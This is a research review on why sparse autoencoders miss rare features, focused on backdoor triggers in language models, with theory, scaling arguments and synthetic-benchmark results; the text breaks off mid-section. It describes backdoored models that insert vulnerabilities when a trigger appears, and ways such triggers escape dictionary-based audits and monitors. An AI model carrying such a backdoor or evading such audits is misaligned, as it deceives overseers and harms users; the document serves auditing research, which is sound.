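# Rare and backdoor features that sparse dictionaries miss

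## What a sparse dictionary is and how it can miss a feature

A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that people can interpret one at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4. Part of the appeal is that researchers might be able to work out what each entry responds to and so learn what the model represents, including things its developers would rather it had not learned.

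Researchers mostly train sparse dictionaries on ordinary text, so a property that rarely appears there may get no entry, even if the model has learned it well. This is a particular problem for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code until a certain string appears in the prompt, and then insert a vulnerability. Whoever plants a backdoor has good reason to pick a trigger that ordinary text does not contain.

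### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this passage is in French". The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum

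$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The assumption has a good deal of evidence behind it but probably doesn't hold everywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review cases such as days of the week, which some models seem to arrange in a circle that no single direction captures.

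A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A model that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, a readout for another picks up a little of it. If most features are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere.

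*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. It is unclear, as the paper says, how much of this geometry carries over to large models.

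Researchers use dictionaries because of superposition. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most $d$ directions, which is too few if the model has more than $d$ features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A dictionary has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is much larger than $d$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

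$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $n$ entries of $z$ are the latents, and $n$ is the dictionary size. Each latent has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the basic design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

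$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

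Two newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK dictionary, which Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU dictionary, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, sets any value below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. Both designs are still in use; *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses JumpReLU. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and it was below 300 in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

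This loss favours accurate reconstruction from few latents, but it has no term for the model's features. Researchers hope that the latents which achieve this will match the features, but each match has to be tested. That is why the dictionary's latents and the model's features have separate names.

The firing frequency of a feature or latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. A dead latent is one that never fires on a stated sample of tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues followed them. Even a latent that correctly tracked something occurring once in 100 million tokens would count as dead in about nine in ten such samples.

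### Four ways to miss a feature

Suppose a model reads descriptions of coloured shapes, and someone has planted a backdoor in it that "blue square" triggers. Suppose also that the model has a feature for blue squares, with its own direction, as well as features for blue things and for squares. The shapes come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which uses them without a backdoor to make a different point.

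The dictionary may have no latent for blue squares. Leask and colleagues found good evidence that dictionaries have such gaps. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information that it had lacked. Shi and colleagues report that adding all of these latents cut the squared error by about 10%. They also point out that the 0.7 cutoff divides a continuous range of similarities.

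If a dictionary has no latent for blue squares, broader latents may reconstruct that part of the activation together. When the blue-square direction lies close to some mixture of the directions for blue and for square, those two latents can fire together and reproduce the activation well. The reconstruction error stays small, and a reader going through the latents one by one finds one that fires on blue skies and another that fires on chessboards, with nothing to suggest a trigger. The two latents firing at once still indicates a blue square, but finding that pattern means searching combinations of latents, and a dictionary of 16 million latents has about 130 trillion pairs.

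Leask and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome. In their illustration, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because one latent fires instead of two. But that dictionary hides that colour and shape are separate properties. For an auditor looking for a blue-square trigger, the six-latent dictionary is worse. Which dictionary is wrong depends on whether the model has a feature for the combination, and an auditor can't tell that from the dictionary alone.

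The other possibility is that nothing rebuilds the blue-square part, and it stays in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error was just noise. Using dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates, and the share fell as dictionaries grew. They think the error contains whole regions of linear structure that the dictionary has mostly failed to learn, including some features that a larger dictionary would pick up. That seems right, but the result doesn't identify any particular feature. They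 also found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In absorption, by contrast, the dictionary does have a latent for blue squares and the list looks complete, but that latent doesn't fire on some blue squares because a more specific latent fires instead. Suppose blue squares appear on 25% of tokens, with plain ones on 20% and striped ones on 5%. A real trigger would be far rarer, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy. With one latent for blue squares and one for stripes, a striped blue square activates both. If each fires with strength 1, the average penalty is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$.

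Suppose we subtract the stripe direction from the encoder row of the blue-square latent, so that this latent stays off when stripes are present, and add the blue-square direction to the decoder column of the stripe latent. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent fires on a striped blue square, and the average penalty drops to 0.25. (If every decoder column must have length one, the stripe latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about 0.27, which is still lower than before.) The reduction is proportional to how often striped blue squares appear, so absorbing a very rare special case lowers the penalty very little.

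This arithmetic shows that absorption can give a lower training loss, but not that training will always find it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this with these frequencies, using four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

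They found the same thing in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, on a scale from 0 to 1.) This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did, and it supplied the missing S information. Ablating the "short" latent, or switching it off, sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the latent's S component, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

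Chanin and colleagues report absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates on this spelling task reached about 0.35. The measure depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and the task is narrow, so the rate for other features could be quite different. Absorption can also be partial. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for dictionaries, describes cases where the main latent still fires, but only weakly, and other latents make up the difference.

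### Two training sets, two frequencies

A feature can be rare in the data used to train the model, in the data used to train the dictionary, or in both. Its frequency in the model's data affects whether the model learns the feature at all, while its frequency in the dictionary's data affects whether the dictionary has any examples from which to learn a latent.

For many features the two frequencies are probably similar, since both datasets tend to be broad samples of text, but for a backdoor they can be very different. The person who plants the blue-square backdoor chooses how often blue squares appear in the model's training data and can pair them with the unwanted behaviour every time. Even a small number of poisoned documents can be enough for the model to learn the trigger. If somebody else then trains a dictionary on a public collection of text that contains no blue squares, the dictionary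 never receives an activation that contains the trigger, even though the model has learned it well.

The amount of training data matters as well as its content. Shi and colleagues cite two studies that each used 500 million tokens to train a single dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, while the GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion. A feature active on one token in 100 million would appear about 5 times in the smaller set and 400 times in the larger. A feature that never occurs in this kind of data would appear in neither set, and adding more of the same data would not help, because the training loss would be the same whether or not the dictionary had a latent for the feature.

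Even so, a latent can fire on inputs unlike anything in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, yet some of the latents responded to images of the same subjects. A trigger that is absent from the training data is unlikely to get its own latent, but it could still activate an existing one if the model represents it along a direction that ordinary text also uses.

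Two comparisons provide some indirect evidence that a dictionary's training data affects how well it captures features in general, though neither involved a backdoor. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries trained on clinical text with general dictionaries, which are trained on a broad sample of text, for the same Gemma model. On clinical text, the clinical dictionaries left less linearly predictable structure in their error. In the other comparison, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, dictionaries trained on one grammatical task came closer to a hand-built reference for that task than general dictionaries did. The general dictionaries had also received less tuning, so the difference may not be entirely due to the data.

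### Why an audit needs the missing entries

One way to audit a model for safety would be to list everything it represents and check the list for anything dangerous. This requires a complete list, and Templeton and colleagues say theirs is not complete. They did find latents for deception, dangerous content and backdoors in code. But the backdoor latents respond to text about compromised software, which is different from revealing a backdoor in the model itself. They also caution that a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie.

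A suspicious latent gives an auditor something to investigate, but finding none is evidence against a backdoor only to the extent that the dictionary would have contained such a latent if the backdoor existed. For example, an auditor might start with a 5% estimate that a model has a backdoor and use an audit that never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that estimate to about 0.5% if the dictionary exposes backdoors 90% of the time, but only to about 4.5% if it exposes them 10% of the time. Both detection rates are made up for illustration, but 10% is more plausible for a trigger absent from the dictionary's data.

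Absorption can cause a monitor to miss cases even when an auditor has built it on the right latent. Chanin and colleagues raise the concern that a latent for deceptive behaviour can look reliable in every example someone inspects and still fail to fire on cases that nobody thought to test.

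## Theory: why training for average error favours frequent features

Training minimises the loss averaged over many tokens, so an error on very few of them adds little to the average. A short calculation shows how small that contribution is and under what conditions a rare feature would still get a latent.

### What one latent saves

Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength $m_i$. Suppose also that its direction has length one and lies at right angles to everything else in the activation. If the dictionary has no latent for this feature, its whole contribution stays in the reconstruction error, which costs $m_i^2$ on each token where the feature is present. If the dictionary has a latent for it that fires with value $z$, the cost on those tokens is $(m_i - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is lowest at $z = m_i - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda m_i - \lambda^2/4$.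 (The sparsity penalty makes the latent fire slightly too weakly.) Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

$$g_i = p_i\left(m_i^2 - \lambda m_i + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p_i\left(m_i - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $m_i$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. Below that strength, a latent saves nothing. When $\lambda$ is small, the saving is roughly $p_i m_i^2$, the firing frequency times the squared magnitude. In a JumpReLU dictionary, where each active latent costs a fixed $\lambda$, it is $p_i(m_i^2 - \lambda)$. A TopK dictionary has no penalty, but a latent that fires takes one of the $k$ places on that token from some other latent.

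Ignoring the penalty, a latent for a feature that is active on 1 token in 1,000 with squared magnitude 1 reduces the average squared error by $10^{-3}$. A latent for a feature that is active on 1 token in a billion with squared magnitude 100 reduces it by only $10^{-7}$. The reduction is 10,000 times larger for the common feature, even though missing the rare one adds 100 times as much error on a token where it is active. For the reductions to be equal, the rare feature would need a squared magnitude of a million, making it 1,000 times as strong as the common one. If the rare feature is a trigger absent from the dictionary's training data, $p_i$ is zero, and a latent for it doesn't reduce the training error however strong the feature is.

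The sparsity penalty is multiplied by the same factor $p_i$ as the error, because a latent adds no penalty on tokens where it is inactive. Rarity therefore shrinks the reduction in loss from adding a latent but never makes it negative. If a dictionary had enough latents for every feature, it would reach its lowest possible loss by giving one to each feature that occurs at all and is strong enough to justify the penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result. As features become extremely sparse, a dictionary with at least as many latents as features can reach its minimum loss by matching them one for one, provided that no two feature directions overlap positively. At the optimum, then, rarity is a problem mainly because there are too few latents to represent every feature.

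### Latents in order of frequency

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this competition for latents into a model of how dictionaries improve with size. They assume that each latent fires for only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles. The average loss then splits into one term per feature:

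$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of latents for feature $i$, $L_i$ is the average loss that the feature causes when it is present, and $n$ is the dictionary size. Minimising the loss means choosing how to divide the $n$ latents among the features.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. The loss $L_i$ is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents don't change it. A feature's latent therefore reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, which is the reduction derived above without the adjustment for weak firing. The loss is lowest when each of the $n$ most frequent features has one latent and rarer features have none, however well the model represents them.

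To get from this to a prediction about dictionary size, suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The loss that more latents could still remove is proportional to the summed frequency of everything past position $n$:

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_n^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

So the removable loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, the same form as the smooth power-law curves that researchers see when they train larger dictionaries. With $\alpha = 0.5$, making the dictionary four times as large halves the removable loss. Including a particular rare feature can require a much larger increase. With the same $\alpha$, a feature 1,000 times rarer than another lies 100 times further down the list, so the dictionary has to be 100 times as large to include it. The loss curve doesn't show which features lie past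 the cutoff.

The predicted order agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, but the value of $\alpha$ is hard to estimate. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two public Gemma 2 dictionaries by firing frequency and measured how steeply the frequencies fell between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, from which they suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one for one. This looks like a slip, because in their notation the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. A slope that shallow also can't continue down an endless list of features, because the frequencies would add up to infinitely many active features per token. The frequencies presumably fall faster further out, where the rare features are, but these measurements don't show how much faster.

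### Curved features that take many latents

The frequency ordering depends on a second latent for the same feature being useless. That may not hold for a feature that forms a curved shape, or manifold, in several dimensions, such as the days-of-the-week circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU dictionaries to reconstruct points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and could take dozens of latents to level off.

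If extra latents keep lowering the loss, a common curved feature competes with rare features for them. Suppose the loss on a curved feature with $n_i$ latents is $n_i^{-\beta}$. The $n_i$-th latent then reduces the average loss by about $p_i\,\beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. For a feature present on 10% of tokens, with $\beta = 0.05$, the thousandth latent still reduces it by about $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is more than the first latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million, which reduces it by at most $10^{-6}$. The 10% is illustrative, but 0.05 is roughly what Michaud and colleagues measured for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions.

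When all features are curved like this, the outcome depends on how $\beta$ compares with $\alpha$. The solution comes from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which models how a neural network divides its capacity among different parts of its data. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

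$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the curved one.

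Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their toy experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the feature varied in strength as well as in position on the curve. The dictionary then used only about $2d_i$ latents for a feature spanning $d_i$ dimensions, two for each axis because a latent can't take negative values. They regard varying strength as the more realistic case, and as probably the best argument against the worry. They also found very few latents with almost identical directions in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, whereas heavy crowding on one curve would produce many.

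Some later evidence points the other way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it took to rebuild curved features such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they used more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions each feature occupied. For the year feature, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on the last digit, and so every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Real dictionaries do seem to have more latents on curved features than the geometry requires. To show that this deprives rare features of latents, researchers would also need to know how fast the surplus grows with dictionary size, which these measurements don't establish.

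### Learning speed

A larger dictionary relieves the shortage of latents, but training still has to find the right direction for each one. Under plain gradient descent, every step moves the decoder directions by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. For latent $i$, with decoder direction $v_i$, the slope on a single token is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_i}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

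which is zero whenever $z_i$ is zero. The direction changes only on tokens where the latent fires, so if the latent fires on one token in a million, only that millionth of the data contributes to the average update.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work through a simple version of this problem for classes of data, such as the different words that a language model has to predict. Each class has its own parameters and an equally easy loss, weighted by its frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the share of the original error that remains is

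$$(1 - \eta\,\pi_k)^t$$

A larger step size would speed up learning for the rare classes, but a step much above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common class, makes training unstable. To apply this to features, suppose the most common one occurs on 1 token in 100 and the step size is $1/\pi_1 = 100$. That feature converges in one step. A feature on one token in a million needs about 7,000 steps to halve its error, and a feature on one token in a billion needs about 7 million.

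They saw the same pattern in real networks. GPT-2 small, trained with gradient descent on small random batches, made little or no progress on rare words. They also added about 10,000 rare classes, with five examples each, to a dataset of handwritten digits, and gradient descent nearly stalled on that half of the data. None of these networks was a sparse dictionary. Gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast when every example is nearly at right angles to every other, but this exception probably doesn't apply to dictionaries, because all the occurrences of one feature share a direction.

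For dictionaries themselves, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a more general result. They treat latents as switches that are on or off, take one batch of data, hold fixed the estimated probability that each latent is on for each example, and ask how quickly the decoder $W$ approaches the best decoder $W^*$ for that batch. Under plain gradient descent,

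$$\frac{d}{dt}(W - W^*) = -\eta\,(W - W^*)\,E$$

where the off-diagonal entries of the matrix $E$ record how often pairs of latents are on together, and the diagonal holds their firing frequencies. The slowest part of the error takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long to shrink by a given fraction as the fastest part. If the $i$-th most common latent has a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, the ratio is at least $n^a$. With $a = 1$ and a million latents, that is a factor of a million.

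The same theorem shows that a corrected update, called the natural gradient, removes the dependence on frequency, and the BeFOND method is partly based on this result. The correction divides out a matrix that comes from the model's prior expectations, and the rates become exactly equal only if that matrix matches $E$. The result about plain gradient descent doesn't depend on this match, but it does assume the fixed batch and the frozen latents. Neither assumption holds in ordinary training, where the data changes at every step and the encoder changes along with the decoder. The theorem also assumes that latents already respond to particular examples. It covers how fast their directions improve, but not how a latent comes to fire on a rare feature in the first place, which may well be the harder part of learning that feature.

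Researchers usually train dictionaries with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. How much this helps rare features depends on the noise in the gradient. Kunstner and colleagues analyse a simple problem without noise, where the gradient for a class is proportional to its frequency, so dividing by the gradient's size removes the frequency completely. Vafaii and colleagues analyse a decoder close to its optimum, where the gradient is mostly noise with a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Dividing $p_i$ by $\sqrt{p_i}$ leaves $\sqrt{p_i}$, so the minimum gap shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. Their calculation also assumes that Adam's running estimates are fixed and that the correct latents are known. Rare features are probably still learned more slowly under Adam,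 but by much less than the analysis of plain gradient descent suggests.

Most mathematical guarantees for dictionary learning do not account for how often each direction occurs. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) gives what may be the first convergence theorem that allows directions to occur with different probabilities. It leaves for future work the case where most directions converge but a few do not, which is the case that matters for missing features.

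### Strong features and shared directions

The argument is weakest for a rare feature that is very strong. Giving a feature a latent reduces average error in proportion to the square of the feature's strength, so a feature ten times as strong as another can be 100 times as rare and give the same reduction. Strength also speeds up learning in a standard dictionary, though the theorem doesn't show this because its latents are only on or off. In a standard dictionary, the latent's value scales with the feature's strength, so the average update to the latent's direction is proportional to $p_i m_i^2$. A backdoor trigger that changes the activation greatly might therefore get a latent after only a few appearances in the data. The theory doesn't predict whether triggers are that strong.

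The argument also changes if the rare feature's direction overlaps with those of common features. If its cosine similarity with an existing latent's direction is $c$, that latent can reconstruct a fraction $c^2$ of the feature's squared magnitude. At a similarity of 0.9, only 19% is left, so a separate latent would reduce the error by about a fifth as much as it would without the overlap. The feature is therefore even less likely to get its own latent, but the dictionary doesn't miss it entirely, because an existing latent can fire when the feature is present.

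Rare features can also share a direction. Suppose 100 chemical terms each appear on one token in 10 million with strength 1, and each has a similarity of 0.8 to a common "toxic chemistry" direction. A latent along the common direction reduces average error by up to $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 64 times the reduction of about $10^{-7}$ from a latent for any single term. A dictionary could therefore easily have a latent for the subject and none for the specific term that an auditor cares about.

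Both cases break the scaling model's assumption of right angles, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. More fundamentally, the savings describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on synthetic data with known features, some of which occurred only alongside others. In the two-feature case, merging such features gives the lowest loss. None of the 200 runs merged them, and none recovered the full set either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match for a typical feature had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. These runs cover only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so the result may be specific to this set-up. Still, it is a reason to treat the frequency ordering as a tendency rather than a rule about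 which features a trained dictionary will contain.

### Geometry as a rival explanation

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that dictionaries miss features because of how their encoders divide up the space of activations, which would mean that even a common feature can be missed. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK encoder can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

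They first tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions, some so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. SpaDE, their own design, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, reached 1 on both. In another test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK got a cluster's error below 20% only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

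Their test on images gives the clearest evidence that something other than frequency is involved. They trained dictionaries on a vision model's activations for ten classes of image, with about 1,500 images in each. The best F1 scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU latents varied from class to class, even though the classes were about equally common.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Each input in these experiments belongs to one concept, as Hindupur and colleagues note, but a language model's activation usually combines many features. The experiments also use two dimensions, which leave very little room to separate clusters, while a language model's activations have thousands. The architecture does impose at least one other limit. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two feature directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum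 of the input can't give the exact probability that either feature is present. More training data does not remove this limit, which applies to common features as well as rare ones.

Both explanations could be true at once, and in the scaling model the geometry of common features leaves rare ones without latents. But the two explanations imply different remedies. If the encoder's geometry is the obstacle, changing the encoder should reveal the feature, and adding more examples of it should make little difference. If frequency is the obstacle, adding examples to the dictionary's training data should produce a latent even if the encoder stays the same. Planted backdoors allow a direct test, because an experimenter can train one dictionary on text that contains the trigger and another on text that doesn't, while keeping the model and the geometry of its activations the same.

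## Synthetic data: which rare features are recovered when the truth is known

Synthetic activations make it possible to count the features a dictionary misses. This can't be done for a real language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Researchers choose the feature directions and how often each feature occurs, train a dictionary on the resulting vectors, and then compare its latents with the features they put in.

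### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction of length one, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap with the others. Even so, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. To make an activation, a program picks which features are present, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength. An activation contains about 34 features on average.

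Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, which imitate hierarchies such as golden retrievers being dogs and dogs being animals. A feature in a tree can occur only when its parent does, at most one child of a parent can occur at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. There are also weak random correlations across all the features.

Feature frequency follows a power law, from 40% of activations for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Average strength varies much less, from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest. If overlap is ignored, a latent for the most common feature reduces the average error about 1,250 times as much as a latent for the rarest, mostly because the common feature appears 800 times as often.

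The benchmark's rare features are rare only compared with its other features. The recommended training set has 200 million activations, so even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times. The benchmark can therefore test whether a dictionary misses features that occur many times in its training data, but a backdoor trigger might never occur in ordinary text.

### Fewer latents than features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents on the benchmark's 16,384 features, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At least three quarters of the features therefore have no latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 dictionaries of this size on the benchmark and assumed that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and leave out the other 12,288. The scaling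 model predicts the same ordering.

The benchmark's main scores don't measure this loss because they are averages over latents, so a feature with no latent doesn't lower them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. The best design in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reached an F1 of about 0.88 across its 4,096 latents. Logistic regression classifiers with access to the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries failed to separate out.

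Features without their own latent can still distort the other latents, because mixing several related features into one latent can reduce the squared error when there are fewer latents than features.

Good reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the features. A matching pursuit dictionary picks its latents one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what the earlier choices left unexplained. In these tests it had the best reconstruction of any design but low MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its MCC and F1 got worse.

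### One latent for every feature

Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage of latents by training dictionaries with 16,384 of them, as many as the benchmark has features. They paired latents and features one to one and averaged F1 over all features, so each missed feature lowered the average. They also averaged F1 over the rarest 25% of features alone.

The table below compares BeFOND with six other methods. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries use the standard encoder. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each activation. Matryoshka is a version of BatchTopK in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first few hundred, and so on. Matching pursuit and the mean-field method have no encoder. The mean-field method estimates the latents iteratively, as BeFOND does, but trains its decoder with Adam. The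 first seven rows are averages over three runs, and the last three are single runs of improved training recipes.

| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest 25% | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU | 0.65 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
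| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.970 | 0.952 | under 1 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.81 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.86 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.84 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |

A dictionary can have one latent available per feature and still fail to recover the rare ones. With their original recipes, the four designs with encoders scored between 0.19 and 0.52 on the rarest quarter of features, and the three that estimate latents iteratively scored between 0.73 and 0.95. An average of 0.19 could mean that a dictionary detects a few of these features well and misses many completely, or that it detects nearly all of them poorly.

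The designs with encoders scored 0.12 to 0.15 lower on rare features than on features overall. But their overall scores were low too, so rarity explains only part of the shortfall. Matching pursuit did slightly better on the rare features than on the rest, which suggests that the effect of rarity on recovery depends a good deal on the method.

Dead latents explain some of the failures. About half of the JumpReLU dictionary's latents were dead, so it couldn't have had a working latent for every feature. But the ReLU dictionary scored only 0.52 on the rare features with under 1% dead latents, since a latent can be active without matching the right feature.

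The improved training recipes raised the JumpReLU score on rare features from 0.19 to 0.73. They lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, used different sparsity targets, and added ways to keep latents alive. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes periodically pointed inactive latents at parts of the reconstruction error, while the BatchTopK recipe guaranteed a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation. Because the recipes changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

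For Matryoshka, the change in sparsity target alone probably made a large difference. The target was 20 active latents per activation in the original recipe and 35 in the improved one. Each activation contains about 34 features, so even a perfect dictionary limited to 20 active latents would miss about 40% of feature occurrences.

### How BeFOND works

Each latent in BeFOND is either on or off. For every activation, the method estimates the probability that each latent is on, using repeated steps instead of one pass through an encoder.

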